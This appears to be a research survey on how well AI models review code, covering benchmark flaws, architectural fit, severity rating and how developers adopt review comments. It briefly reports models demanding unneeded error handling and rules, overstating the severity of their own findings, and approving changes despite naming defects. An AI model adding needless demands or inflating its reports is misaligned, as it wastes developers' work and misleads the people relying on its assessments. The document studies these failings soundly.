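Such cases are common in benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the newer benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. In some, the tests enforce requirements that the task description omits and nobody could reasonably infer. In others, the description points towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI notes that people wrote the original issues and pull requests for one another, often during long exchanges, so the description, code and tests don't always match. Its auditing agents had access to the repository because nearby code and conventions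 can often resolve an ambiguity that seems unresolvable from the task description alone.

Even the accepted fix is an incomplete guide to intent. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 review its own solutions to SWE-bench tasks. They identified 60 possible problems in its first solutions to the 405 tasks that it had solved both before and after this review. They based most of these on reading the code alone, but they ran nine of the cases, and six confirmed a shortcoming in behaviour that the issue or the existing documentation supports. The project's own fix also missed some of this behaviour, so a reviewer who correctly pointed out the omission could lose marks on the benchmark.

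None of these studies gave human newcomers the same material as the models, so we don't know how much of the 45% that Opus accepted would have been caught by a good human reviewer.

### Checking a finding by repairing the code

False findings do harm if a coding agent acts on them. In *CIVER*, Song, Haque and colleagues (2026) had an agent work on 121 issues. It resolved 61% with no review, 93% with an accurate review and 53% with a false one.

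CIVER tries to filter out false findings by testing how well each one fits the code after different edits. GPT-5.6 reviews the pull request, and for each finding a model then proposes an edit that repairs the claimed defect, an edit to something unrelated, and a rewrite that keeps the program's behaviour the same, such as renaming a variable. A small trained network scores how well the finding fits each version. If `cancel_order` really lacks a null check, the score should fall after the edit that adds one and stay the same after the other two.

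On AACR-Bench, a collection of pull requests with expert-checked findings, filtering findings with CIVER reduced false ones from 2.14 to 1.65 per pull request and barely changed recall (58% to 57%). But CIVER is still weak at telling valid findings from invalid ones. Given a random finding of each kind, it scores the valid one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the unfiltered reviewer and 50% for guessing. Accurate reviews produced a large gain, but CIVER can't yet reliably identify which reviews are accurate.

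The method also can't determine intent by itself. If someone replaces the store credit with a card refund, the complaint "the customer receives store credit" no longer applies, just as a complaint about a real defect stops applying once the defect is fixed. This would happen even if the shop had wanted store credit all along.

Generating a test from the issue has a similar weakness, because the model that writes the test must guess what the issue means. In Guo and colleagues' system, 82% of the changes that failed such a test were faulty. Only 30% of those that passed were correct, compared with 26% of all changes, so passing was almost no evidence that a change was correct.

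### Do confident descriptions sway the verdict?

Showing reviewers the same code with different descriptions would test directly whether the description affects the review. Shen and colleagues plan a study that varies a note from the change's author, but for now the evidence is mostly indirect. The misleading description in the Selenium task may have caused the models to miss the bug, but they might have missed it anyway, since nobody ran the task without the description.

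An agent's account of its own work can be useful when it is honest. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, honest accounts revealed 19 of 24 planted omissions. The complete log of the agent's work was less helpful. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B caught only 17% of omissions when given the log, perhaps because a long series of sensible steps makes the result look complete.

Human reviewers respond differently to different agents, but the reason is unclear. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues analysed 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026). OpenAI's Codex used headings and lists the most, and developers merged 82.6% of its pull requests, compared with 43.0% for GitHub Copilot. But Codex also made smaller changes, which are easier to approve however well the agent describes them.

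A reviewing tool could have the model list what the issue requires before showing it the pull request's description. The tool could also open any test result the description cites, since the description may sound convincing even if nobody ran the test. It is an open question whether listing the requirements first improves verdicts on real pull requests.

### When should a reviewer ask?

In most of these experiments, the reviewer must either accept or reject the change. That suits the explicit refund request but not the one that leaves the behaviour unstated, where either answer is a guess. Allowing the reviewer to ask a question would help there. It would also suit many of the 111 reviews in which the model named a defect but approved the change anyway, since the model could have asked whether the behaviour mattered.

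Guo and colleagues allowed "uncertain" as an answer, but their system used it too rarely. Automatic checks could not decide 85 of 121 changes, which then went to Llama 3.1 8B. It answered "uncertain" 13 times and produced 19 of the system's 21 false rejections. A stronger model might judge its own uncertainty better, but GPT-4.1, which withheld a verdict much more readily, did so on 40 of 61 correct changes. Developers would soon lose patience with a reviewer that questioned about two thirds of correct changes.

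In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said that when they were still unsure about a change, they were more likely to withhold approval if an AI had written it than if a human had. These answers are self-reported and may not match what reviewers actually do.

A question is worth asking when two readings of the request lead to different behaviour, the repository doesn't show which is right, and a wrong guess would matter to somebody. A question about the refund meets all three conditions when the request doesn't specify what should happen. The name of a helper function isn't worth a question, because only people reading the code will notice it.

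The reviewer should look for the answer before asking, and show what it found. For the refund, it might write: "Cancelling gives store credit, but returning a delivered order refunds the card. The request doesn't mention refunds. Which do you want here?" The question should go to whoever asked for the feature. The agent that wrote the code may answer just as confidently, but it worked from only the same request.

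## Can a model tell whether a change fits the system's architecture?

Suppose the shop's developer learns that refunds should go to the original card and corrects `cancel_order`, which now also handles unknown order numbers. The tests pass and customers get their money. But the function still calls the payment provider directly instead of using the shop's payments module, which is a problem of architectural fit.

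There is less research on judging architectural fit than on finding defects, partly because benchmark makers tend to avoid it. Yang and colleagues, for example, limited CRBugBench to bugs and left the more subjective or specialised parts of review to people. Review tools also concentrate on defects. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* reports that the share of CodeRabbit's comments about how the code functions was rising by 0.7% a month.

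Existing studies suggest that a model's success at judging architectural fit depends largely on how explicit the design rule is. Models do well when a team has written down a decision and the source code shows whether developers followed it. They have more trouble with rules that appear only in old review comments, and the most trouble when a change raises a design question that the team hasn't settled. The studies use different models and measures, so their scores don't measure the size of these differences.

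### Decisions that a team has written down

In the easiest case, the shop's repository contains an architecture decision record stating that all calls to the payment provider must go through the payments module, which logs each transaction for the accountants. The reviewer then has the rule and the reason for it, and only has to check the code against them.

Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, tested this kind of comparison on 980 decision records from 109 open-source projects. Some records held several decisions, and the final set had 1,317 decisions. For each decision, a search program picked the five pieces of source code that most resembled it. Marco-o1, a small open model with 7.6 billion parameters, received the decision and the five pieces and classified the code as following the decision, not following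 it, or insufficient to tell. Three other small models (Mistral Nemo, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B) received the same material along with Marco-o1's answer and judged whether the answer was right.

Human experts checked a random sample of 305 decisions. Marco-o1 was right about 91.1% of them and Qwen3 about 90.4%, compared with 85.2% for Mistral Nemo and 82.9% for Llama. The published rates imply these counts for Marco-o1:

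| Correct answer | Decisions | Marco-o1 was right |
|---|---|---|
| The code follows the decision | 179 | 179 |
| The code doesn't follow it | 65 | 57 |
| The code can't settle the question | 61 | 42 |

Always answering "follows" would have been right 59% of the time. Of Marco-o1's 61 reports of violations, 57 were correct. In 20 of its 27 errors, it answered that the code followed a decision when the code either broke the decision or did not contain enough information to tell. A reviewer with this tendency would approve some changes it had no grounds to approve.

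The 91% figure only measures how well the model judged five pieces of code. The experts judged from the same five pieces, so if the search missed the one file that bypassed the payments module, both the model and the expert could conclude that the project followed its decision. The instructions also told the models to answer "not followed" when they saw no trace of a decision, so a failed search could look like a violation. The experts also read the models' reasoning while checking each case, which may have nudged them towards agreement.

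Su and colleagues began with a decision and searched for code, but a pull request reviewer has to find the decisions that apply to the changed code. The direct call to the provider is visible in the diff, but the relevant record may be one of dozens. A current reviewing agent could search for that record, and would probably read it better than these four small models did. Nobody has yet published a test of the best models of late 2026 on this task.

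### Decisions that the source code doesn't show

On 92 of the 305 decisions, at least one of the four models was wrong. Su and colleagues sorted these 92 by kind of decision. The examples in the table are invented for the shop.

| Kind of decision | Share of the 92 | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and deployment | 42% | Only the payments server holds the provider's password |
| Principles and intentions | 26% | Keep the payments module easy to replace |
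| Interactions between modules | 17% | The payments module logs a refund before the order changes status |
| Complicated conditions | 10% | Version 3 of the app may call the provider directly, but later versions may not |
| Conditions at run time | 4% | Hold back refunds while the provider is responding slowly |

These figures are shares of the errors. Error rates can't be calculated because Su and colleagues don't report how many decisions of each kind the sample contained. Infrastructure decisions may have the largest share simply because they are common. The models may also have lacked the evidence to judge them. The researchers supplied only source-code files, so they probably left out many of the configuration files where such decisions take effect.

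Better models should avoid only some of these errors. In 45% of the cases, a model misread the decision or its logic, for instance by treating partial compliance as full compliance. In another 28%, the answer depended on information that was not in the code. For example, even a stronger model could not tell from the shop's Python files which server holds the provider's password.

Writing a rule more precisely can help even weak models follow it. In a code-writing experiment, *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) compared several ways of describing the same architecture. Typed interfaces, which state in code what each module offers and what data it accepts, were the only format that all six models followed fully. A program could check about 80% of that architecture. A simple script could also check the payments rule by listing every file that calls the provider and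 rejecting any file outside the payments module. However, such checkers can miss dependencies. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which ten of them reported an average of 77% of the dependencies in the code used to test them.

The bigger obstacle is a lack of good records to check against. The same paper cites a study of 395 developers that found architecture documentation was mostly incomplete, informal and outdated, and that teams seldom checked whether the code conformed to it. Even among open-source projects that keep decision records, roughly half have five or fewer, according to earlier research that Su and colleagues cite. An outdated record can also mislead a reviewer. If the shop replaced its payments module last year without updating the record, a model that accurately compares the code with that record could still reject a correct change.

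### Rules in old review comments

Perhaps the shop has no decision record, but last year a developer called the provider directly from the returns page, and a colleague commented, "Please go through payments, or the accountants won't see this." The developer changed the code and the team merged it. The rule and its reason are now in a closed pull request that nobody is likely to read again.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, collected rules of this kind for a benchmark called SWE-Shield. A model read past review discussions, six comments at a time, and extracted each design suggestion with its reasons. It then compared the code before and after the discussion to check whether the author had adopted the suggestion. Suggestions about the same problem became one "design constraint", which lists the possible solutions and when each applies. Human annotators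 checked which constraints were relevant to which issues. The benchmark has 1,787 constraints for 495 issues in six projects, including Django and Ansible.

Yu and colleagues then examined fixes for these issues written by coding agents that used models from 2025. Three models voted on whether each fix satisfied a constraint, violated it, or fell outside its scope. On the Django and SymPy issues, an agent using Gemini 3 Pro passed the tests 77.0% of the time. But only 42.8% of its fixes satisfied every constraint that applied, while 36.2% violated at least one, and no constraint applied to the remaining 21.0%. On harder issues from the other four projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best compliance, satisfying every applicable constraint in 50.2% of its fixes and violating at least one in 37.2%.

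Passing the tests barely predicted compliance. On the harder issues, 53% of Sonnet's passing fixes satisfied every applicable constraint, compared with 48% of its failing ones. The paper's figure for fixes that pass the tests but violate a constraint is too high. It is 42.4% for the Gemini agent, but only 36.2% of that agent's fixes violated any constraint. The two figures are consistent only if the 42.4% also includes passing fixes to which no constraint applied.

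It is also hard to judge whether a violation rate of 36% is high. An issue has 3.6 constraints on average, and breaking any one of them counts as a violation. A developer who satisfied each of three constraints 80% of the time, independently, would satisfy all three only 51% of the time. Yu and colleagues noticed that some of the projects' own accepted fixes also break constraints, but they don't report how often, so there is no human rate to compare with.

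Some of the constraints concern plain defects. In one Django issue, a database query returned duplicate results. An early patch removed them with a function called `distinct()` and passed the tests, but developers later withdrew it because it failed on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The issue stayed open for almost ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. The Gemini agent also used `distinct()` and passed every benchmark test. The old discussion would have warned a reviewer about the PostgreSQL failure, but that failure is more a matter of correctness than of architectural fit.

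These results come from models writing code. The closest thing to a test of reviewing is the panel of three models, which was given both the fix and the constraint and agreed with human experts 80.8% of the time. Models can therefore apply a rule from an old discussion fairly well once somebody has found it for them, but they make many mistakes.

Giving the agents the rules didn't guarantee compliance either. When Yu and colleagues gave them the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their fixes, Sonnet's violation rate fell from 37.2% to 30.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 39.9% to 35.3%. After the revisions, all the models except GPT-5 passed fewer tests. In one Django fix, the agent was supposed to reuse existing functions for finding a minimum and a maximum, but its revised code used them in some cases and its own version in others. In the shop, this would be like sending card refunds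 through the payments module but calling the provider directly for gift cards. Some of the remaining violations may be the panel's mistakes, since it disagreed with people about a fifth of the time.

### Choices that nobody has settled

Now suppose the shop has no rule. The payments module sends refunds to the provider in one batch each night and logs them all in one place. A direct call returns the customer's money immediately, but accountants then have to collect the records from two places. Both designs work, and the better one depends on whether the shop cares more about fast refunds or simple accounting. A reviewer's first task is to notice this design trade-off.

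*Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect such choices. Its main example concerns how Linux erases memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, hands out memory in blocks called pages. It must erase a page before another program uses it, or the new program could read the previous program's data. One patch fixed a case in which old data could remain in a "huge" page, which is many times the normal size.

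The patch cleared the page with `folio_zero_range()`, which can clear the whole page at once. Reviewers suggested `folio_zero_user()`, which clears it in smaller parts and lets other tasks run in between. Clearing it all at once is faster, but pausing keeps the rest of the system responsive. The better choice depends on the page size, the processor type and how readily the kernel is set up to interrupt long jobs. Both functions clear the page correctly, so an ordinary test of the result would pass with either.

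Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, DesignReviewBench, from 6,542 email discussions about memory-management patches between January 2025 and August 2026. They kept a case only if reviewers had considered at least two real options and the final design differed from the one first submitted and had reached the official kernel. Two models and two people had to approve each case. That left 79 trade-offs in 72 patch series (sets of related patches).

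Seven systems, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, then reviewed the original patches. Three judge models gave each finding one point for identifying a known trade-off, half a point for identifying part of it, and nothing otherwise. Precision, recall and F1 include this partial credit.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, a general coding agent | 13.6% | 23.6% | 0.173 |
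| OpenCode with keyword search of old review emails | 15.5% | 22.6% | 0.184 |
| OpenCode with the eight most similar old emails | 18.3% | 24.9% | 0.211 |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 17.3% | 27.2% | 0.211 |
| OpenCodeReview | 8.7% | 27.4% | 0.132 |
| Sashiko, the Linux Foundation's kernel reviewer | 15.1% | 36.3% | 0.213 |
| DesignLore, Zhou and colleagues' own system | 18.9% | 41.1% | 0.259 |

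Sashiko was the best of the six existing or simpler systems, with an F1 of 0.213. Even with partial credit, it recovered little more than a third of the trade-offs. The test conditions favoured the models in one respect, because every system had instructions to look for design trade-offs, which a team's ordinary review prompt may not mention.

The choice of model mattered a lot. With DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash instead of GPT-5.6 Luna, Sashiko's F1 rose to 0.255 and DesignLore's to 0.297, with a recall of 64.9%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, they fell to 0.115 and 0.160. Switching to DeepSeek improved Sashiko almost as much as replacing it with DesignLore would have. DeepSeek may have had an advantage, though, because it also helped select the reference trade-offs and was one of the three judges. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both stronger than GPT-5.6 Luna, were used only as judges or to prepare the data,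 so the results may understate what a reviewer built on the best models could find.

### Reusing past decisions

DesignLore tries to supply the experience of a long-serving kernel developer. A model reads old review threads, breaks each one into individual suggestions, and links every suggestion to the earlier one that it refines, competes with or follows from. It then combines the suggestions about each question into a "decision case", which records the problem, the code pattern that raised it, the options with their advantages and conditions, the final choice and the reasons. Combining them matters because the reasoning is often scattered, as in the discussions about clearing memory, where the proposal, the objection and the compromise were in different emails.

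Next, DesignLore sorts the cases by code pattern, because a useful precedent may concern other files and use different words. In the shop, the comment about the returns page doesn't mention orders or cancellations, so a text search for those words would miss it. But a case filed under "code outside the payments module moves money" would match `cancel_order`.

When a new patch arrives, the agent identifies its code patterns, looks up related cases and lists possible concerns, each with a condition to check. It then checks each concern against the current code and drops those that no longer apply. For example, if the shop's accountants now get their records straight from the provider, the old reason for using the payments module is gone, and the agent should not repeat the objection.

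It is less clear that the past decisions themselves produce the improvement. Giving OpenCode access to them raised its F1 from 0.173 to 0.184, and sorting them by code pattern raised it to 0.192. Precision improved at both steps, but recall fell from 23.6% to 20.7%. Recall doubled only when Zhou and colleagues added the last stage, in which the agent lists possible concerns and checks each one. They did not test that stage without the past decisions, so some or most of its benefit may come from listing and checking concerns. Sashiko, which follows a detailed review procedure without the past decisions, performed nearly as well.

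DesignLore's lead over Sashiko is also small in absolute terms. The difference in recall is about four of the 79 trade-offs, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. DesignLore beat Sashiko with all four models tested, so its lead is less likely to be luck. But when Zhou and colleagues added DesignLore to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, F1 rose by only 3.9%.

The page-clearing example illustrates the idea, but DesignLore could not have used its precedent during the test. Zhou and colleagues point to a similar discussion from April 2025, in which a reviewer proposed clearing memory in limited batches, but they gave DesignLore only emails from 2021 to 2024 to avoid leaking answers. Building the archive from 8,382 threads cost about $325, and each review then cost five cents, half as much as with Sashiko.

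### Why an unmatched finding may be right

At a precision of 18.9%, about four out of five findings didn't match the reference list, but some of them may still have been correct. The list contains only trade-offs that the kernel's reviewers raised and that changed the final design. A model would get no credit for pointing out a choice that reviewers discussed but left unchanged, or a real trade-off that everyone had missed.

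DesignLore's scores imply that it made roughly 170 findings, if no two matched the same trade-off, but the list has only 79 trade-offs. A reviewer that made as many findings and identified every trade-off exactly would still have had a precision of only 46%. The matching seems sound, since the judges' scores agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 100 pairs. The weakness is that the list is incomplete, which is a common problem in review benchmarks.

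The unmatched findings could also be mostly useless. A reviewer can suggest another way to write almost any piece of code, and Zhou and colleagues did not have kernel developers judge whether these findings were worth discussing. Recall is therefore the more informative figure. DesignLore missed more than half of the trade-offs that mattered enough to change a patch, or about a third with DeepSeek.

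DesignReviewBench also doesn't test whether a model that recognises a trade-off recommends the right option. *LLMs as Assistants in Software Architecture Design* (2026) compared models' design decisions with those of human architects. The models suggested relevant options, but the architects often disagreed with or distrusted them because the models lacked context and were inconsistent. For the shop, a comment explaining that nightly refunds are slower but easier to audit could be useful even if the model has no good basis for recommending or rejecting them.

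### Are models better at structure than at logic?

Some sources seem to suggest the opposite, that models understand a system's structure better than its detailed logic. The title of a blog post by Staron (2026), *Junior Architects with Shaky Logic*, gives that impression, but the post summarises an experiment that tested neither architecture nor reviewing. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. GPT-4o and two smaller open models wrote 212 small changes to C programs, each within a single function, and the researchers checked whether the code compiled and worked.

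In that experiment, the result closest to architecture was that the models often called functions or used variables that didn't exist in the project. When asked to write a function that returns the size of an object in the jansson library, GPT-4o and one of the open models both called `hashtable_size()`, which neither the library nor their own code defined.

*Can You Trust GPT with Your System Design?*, a post by Staron, compares language models to junior architects with "a photographic memory but a shaky grasp of logic". It describes a study in which 14 engineers questioned GPT about the architecture of Hadoop's distributed file system. GPT's answers included a moderate share of the correct facts but also many false ones, and they were noticeably worse when the engineers asked why the designers had chosen a solution. This supports the view that models describe what a system contains more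 reliably than they explain why it was designed that way.

The March version of CR-Bench reports that all the reviewers tested were effective at finding "structural" defects, but this doesn't show that they can judge architectural fit. In the November version, Pereira and colleagues explain that the category consists mostly of errors in a program's logical flow and covers 82.8% of the 174 defects. They also filtered out defects that a reviewer could recognise only with outside context, which the payments module example requires. The March version reports good results for interface and integration defects too, but those are faults in how parts work together, and the shop's direct call to the provider works.

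### Does architecture belong in pull-request review?

If models are weak at judging architectural fit, teams could assess it outside the review of individual changes. As part of a wider case against mandatory human review, Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that design documents, decision records and separate architecture reviews protect a system's design better than inspecting one change at a time. Monperrus adds that human reviewers rarely provide architectural judgement in pull requests, since most of their comments concern surface defects and style.

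Zhou and colleagues' figures seem to contradict this. In a random sample of 600 review threads from the kernel's memory-management mailing list, 60.29% involved at least one design trade-off. The share was 47% in 2021 and has been around 60% or slightly higher every year since.

However, the two claims are compatible because Monperrus relies on studies that classified individual comments, such as Bacchelli and Bird's, while Zhou and colleagues counted whole threads. A thread contained about three decisions on average, and one trade-off among them was enough for the thread to count. Most comments can therefore be minor even when most threads include a design choice. Many of these choices are also smaller than what Monperrus means by architecture. For example, choosing a function to clear a page affects performance, but it doesn't duplicate an existing module or block future extensions.

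A more serious problem for Monperrus's proposal is that a team can't document a choice before anyone has noticed it. In the Django issue about duplicate results, the reviewers compared the three solutions while reviewing a pull request. In the kernel threads, the annotators found an earlier precedent for at least one decision in only about a third of cases. They probably missed some precedents because they looked at only eight candidates per decision.

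Coding agents make this problem worse because they often choose a structure while doing a task that seems unrelated to architecture. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) cites research by Konrad and colleagues on such decisions, which nobody reviews as architecture. In that research, changing only the wording of a prompt produced systems with different structures. If no architect discussed the design beforehand, the pull request may be the first chance anyone has to see it.

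Monperrus would still have people approve new architecture choices, but somebody first has to recognise which changes contain one. DesignReviewBench measures something close to this skill, and the systems built on GPT-5.6 Luna missed most of the trade-offs. Until agents get better at this, many design decisions would go unexamined if architects reviewed only the changes that agents flag.

Documents and reviews are better seen as serving different purposes. The shop should write down its payments rule, and a script could enforce most of it. But only reviewing this particular change will show that `cancel_order` bypasses the module, or that the developer had a good reason for bypassing it. If the reason was good, the team may need to change the record rather than the code.

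The 60% figure should not be applied to other software without more evidence. Memory management is an old and central part of the kernel. It has to run well on very different machines, and small choices there can affect every program on a computer, so trade-offs are probably more common than in an online shop. The sample also included only threads that the researchers considered eligible, which may leave out patches that drew no discussion. Models did the labelling, although ten developers rated a sample of the extracted decisions highly. Yu and colleagues found design constraints in the review comments of six other projects, so such discussions happen elsewhere, but their study did not measure how often.

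DesignLore may be even harder to transfer to other projects than the 60% figure, because it depends on years of detailed public argument about design. A team that settles such questions in conversation, or merges most changes without comment, would leave it little to extract. The models' training data may also include some of the kernel's discussions, but it is unlikely to include a private company's reasons for its design choices. The company's trade-offs might be simpler than the kernel's, but a model would have less information about them.

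## Can a model judge whether a problem is worth fixing?

A finding can be true and still not deserve a fix. Suppose the shop's developer has moved the refund into the payments module, and a model then points out that `cancel_order` doesn't handle an order with a negative total. It proposes this addition:

```
+     if order.total < 0:
+         log.warning("Negative total, order not cancelled")
+         return
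```

The function does lack this check, but the shop's database rejects any order with a negative total, so none can reach the function. The table compares this finding with the earlier one about unknown order numbers.

| What to weigh | Negative total | Unknown order number |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the failure? | Impossible while the database rule stands | Rare, since customers choose from their own orders |
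| How serious would it be? | The shop might try to charge a customer instead of paying them | The request crashes, but no money moves |
| What does the fix cost? | Three lines, and a test with an order that the shop can't create | One line and a simple test |
| What complexity does it add? | A branch that never runs but that every later reader has to understand | Very little |
| What has the team accepted? | It relies on the database to check totals | Nothing on this point |

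The extra check could even do harm. If someone removed the database rule by mistake, the check would silently skip the cancellation. Without the check, the payment provider would probably reject the refund with an error that people would notice.

An agent can find the database rule by opening the right file, but it is often harder to find out which problems a team has decided to tolerate. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin and colleagues describe a function that fetches details of an election board from a server. CodeRabbit asked for error handling, and the developer replied that none was intended "during this prototype phase". CodeRabbit's proposed code would also have done little good, because it logged the error and then raised it again, leaving the caller to deal with it. Models that judge code are known to ask for unneeded error handling. Farrag cites a 2024 study by Tong and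 Zhang in which such demands made a model too strict.

### Do models rate severity correctly?

Most of the evidence on severity comes from security, which has a standard scale. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) combines eight ratings, such as whether an attacker needs an account, into a score from 0 to 10 and a level from "none" to "critical". In *From Description to Score* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini and Grok were the best of six models at assigning these ratings. They were good at judging how an attacker reaches the flaw and whether a victim has to do anything, but worse at judging what privileges the attacker needs and whether the attack makes the system unavailable.

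Models tend to overrate the severity of problems. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, 240 vulnerability reports from a bug bounty platform. The vendor and the reporter had agreed on a severity score for each. The best prompted model chose the right level for 49.6% of the reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2%. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

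Feng and colleagues suggest a reason that also applies to code review. A high rating needs only one plausible way for things to go badly, but a low rating requires ruling out every worse outcome, and a report seldom contains the evidence to do that. In the shop example, anyone can imagine what a negative total might do, but dismissing the problem requires knowing about the database rule.

The reports probably made the models look worse than they would in code review, because people who earn more for severe flaws have a reason to exaggerate. But a much stronger model also overrated problems it had found itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real,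 but only 1,094 as high or critical, so about 31% of the real problems were less serious than the model had estimated. The figures don't show how often the model underrated problems, because they cover only findings it rated high or critical.

In an earlier, more favourable check, expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in about 90% of 198 reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*. The later sample is probably the better guide because it is almost nine times as large. The security company XBOW (2026) also found that the model tends to overstate how much its findings matter in practice.

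There is much less evidence about severity labels on ordinary review comments. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb declined to treat CodeRabbit's labels as an ordered scale. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, CodeRabbit marked an endless loop as "critical", but the loop could not happen because the server decides when there are no more pages to load. *From Static to Dynamic* confirms that models find serious defects more often than trivial ones, but that doesn't mean they can tell a developer which defects are serious.

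### How often developers adopt suggestions

Benchmarks rarely measure whether a finding was worth raising. Even the strict judging instructions that Pereira and colleagues used count a comment as valid if it is correct, can be acted on and improves something such as readability. A correct suggestion to rename a variable would therefore count even if the team will delete that code next week. For this reason, researchers also study what developers do with the comments they receive.

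In the 278,790 conversations that Zhong and colleagues collected, a language model sorted the opening comments from agents and human reviewers by purpose. More than 95% of the agents' comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect. Human reviewers also suggested improvements in about half of their comments, but in 31% of their comments on human-written code they were trying to understand the change. One reviewer, for example, asked why the author was removing a stand-in login from some tests. Such a question can reveal that a choice was deliberate before anyone proposes to undo it. Agents rarely ask such questions. On human-written code, 87.7% of their comments criticised something and proposed a remedy without asking a question, compared with 31.3% of human comments.

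The adoption figures cover only specific edits. An edit counted as adopted only if it left the line closer to the suggestion than to the old code and remained in place until the merge.

| | Human reviewers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations started | 123,393 | 155,397 |
| Edits proposed | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| All edits adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Improvements adopted | 59.2% | 16.8% |
| Defect fixes adopted | 53.7% | 16.7% |
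| Average change in lines of code per adopted edit | +0.087 | +0.241 |
| Average change in cyclomatic complexity per adopted edit | −0.063 | +0.044 |

The gap in adoption rates is about as wide for improvements as for defect fixes, so it isn't due to agents commenting on different subjects. By these rates, developers adopted about 14,600 edits from agents and 14,500 from humans, but agents also proposed about 73,000 edits that developers did not adopt, compared with 11,000 from humans.

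Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code, so each added `if` normally raises it by one. On average, 100 adopted agent edits added 24 lines and four paths, while 100 human edits added nine lines and removed six paths. These differences are statistically significant but tiny. They don't show that the agents' edits were worse, because Zhong and colleagues did not compare edits of the same type. About 38% of the agents' edits were defect fixes, which often need an extra check, compared with 2% of the humans'. The pattern also varied by product, and adopted edits from the review tool Greptile reduced complexity by almost one path each.

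### What adoption rates leave out

Developers can act on good advice without adopting the edit that came with it. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 edits that agents suggested and that somebody replied to, but that weren't adopted. The most common reason for not adopting an edit was that it was incorrect (28.7%). But in 24.0% of cases the developer had fixed the problem another way, and in another 11.2% the developer said it was fixed although the researchers found no matching change. In about 8.5%, the developer put the work off. So the developer may have agreed that something needed doing in up to 44% of these cases. That share can't be applied to all unadopted edits, because at least 85% of the conversations that agents started ended without a reply.

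The gap is narrower on a broader measure that also counts advice given only in words. When humans reviewed human-written code, 47.6% of conversations led directly to a related change that the project kept. When agents reviewed it, 24.5% led to such a change straight after the agent's comment. Humans attach an edit to only about a fifth of their comments. They may do so when the fix is small and obvious, which would raise the adoption rate of their edits.

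Other measures give much higher figures. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) counted how many of 54,713 agent comments in Python projects a project member had marked as resolved. The share was 72.9% for GitHub Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. People can also mark a comment as resolved to dismiss it, so these figures don't establish that developers followed most of the advice. The figures also miss some accepted advice, since 114 of 470 discussions under unresolved comments showed that the developer had accepted it.

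Developers may also accept bad advice, especially when it is easy to apply. Cynthia and colleagues found that people acted on 75.5% of comments with a ready-made edit and 64.6% of those without one. The edit may make a comment more convincing, or it may just save typing. A developer in a hurry might accept the negative-total check with one click, and it would count as a success. None of these studies checked whether the adopted changes made the software work better. If a coding agent handles the comments, adoption may be even weaker evidence that a comment was worthwhile, since agents sometimes damage correct code when told it is faulty.

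Finally, developers may respond differently to the same comment depending on whether a bot or a colleague posts it. A human reviewer can often hold up a merge until the developer answers, while a bot can usually be ignored without consequence. Bot and human comments also overlap. Newman and colleagues report that developers sometimes relay AI comments, partly to reduce social tension, and Zhong and colleagues could not detect AI-written comments posted from human accounts. A fairer test would post identical comments under bot and human names, which neither Zhong's nor Cynthia's team did.

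### Why developers reject comments

Lin and colleagues studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a code review bot, between September 2023 and September 2025. Of 332,693 comments, 31,073 received a reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of these and discussed 7.3% with colleagues, and the other 56.3% counted as rejected. These percentages cover only comments that received a reply, and a developer who agrees may fix the code without replying. The model that labelled the replies was also told to choose "rejected" whenever a reply neither clearly accepted the comment nor addressed another person, so some questions to the bot probably count as rejections.

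The reasons for rejection say more about judgement than the rate does.

| Reason | Share of 17,500 rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style or method | 18.3% |
| The suggestion went beyond the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Somebody had already dealt with the matter or was doing so | 4.7% |

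Lin and colleagues class 42% of the rejected comments as valid but unwanted, a category that combines deliberate choices and preferences. They count comments outside the purpose of the change as invalid, but many of those may also have been true. Including them would raise the share to 52%.

As CodeRabbit improved, the share of comments that were valid but rejected rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month, while the share that were invalid fell by the same amount. This makes sense if better models make fewer factual mistakes but have little more information about what each team wants. Developers rejected 31.6% of comments about maintainability as valid but unwanted, compared with 21.1% of comments about function.

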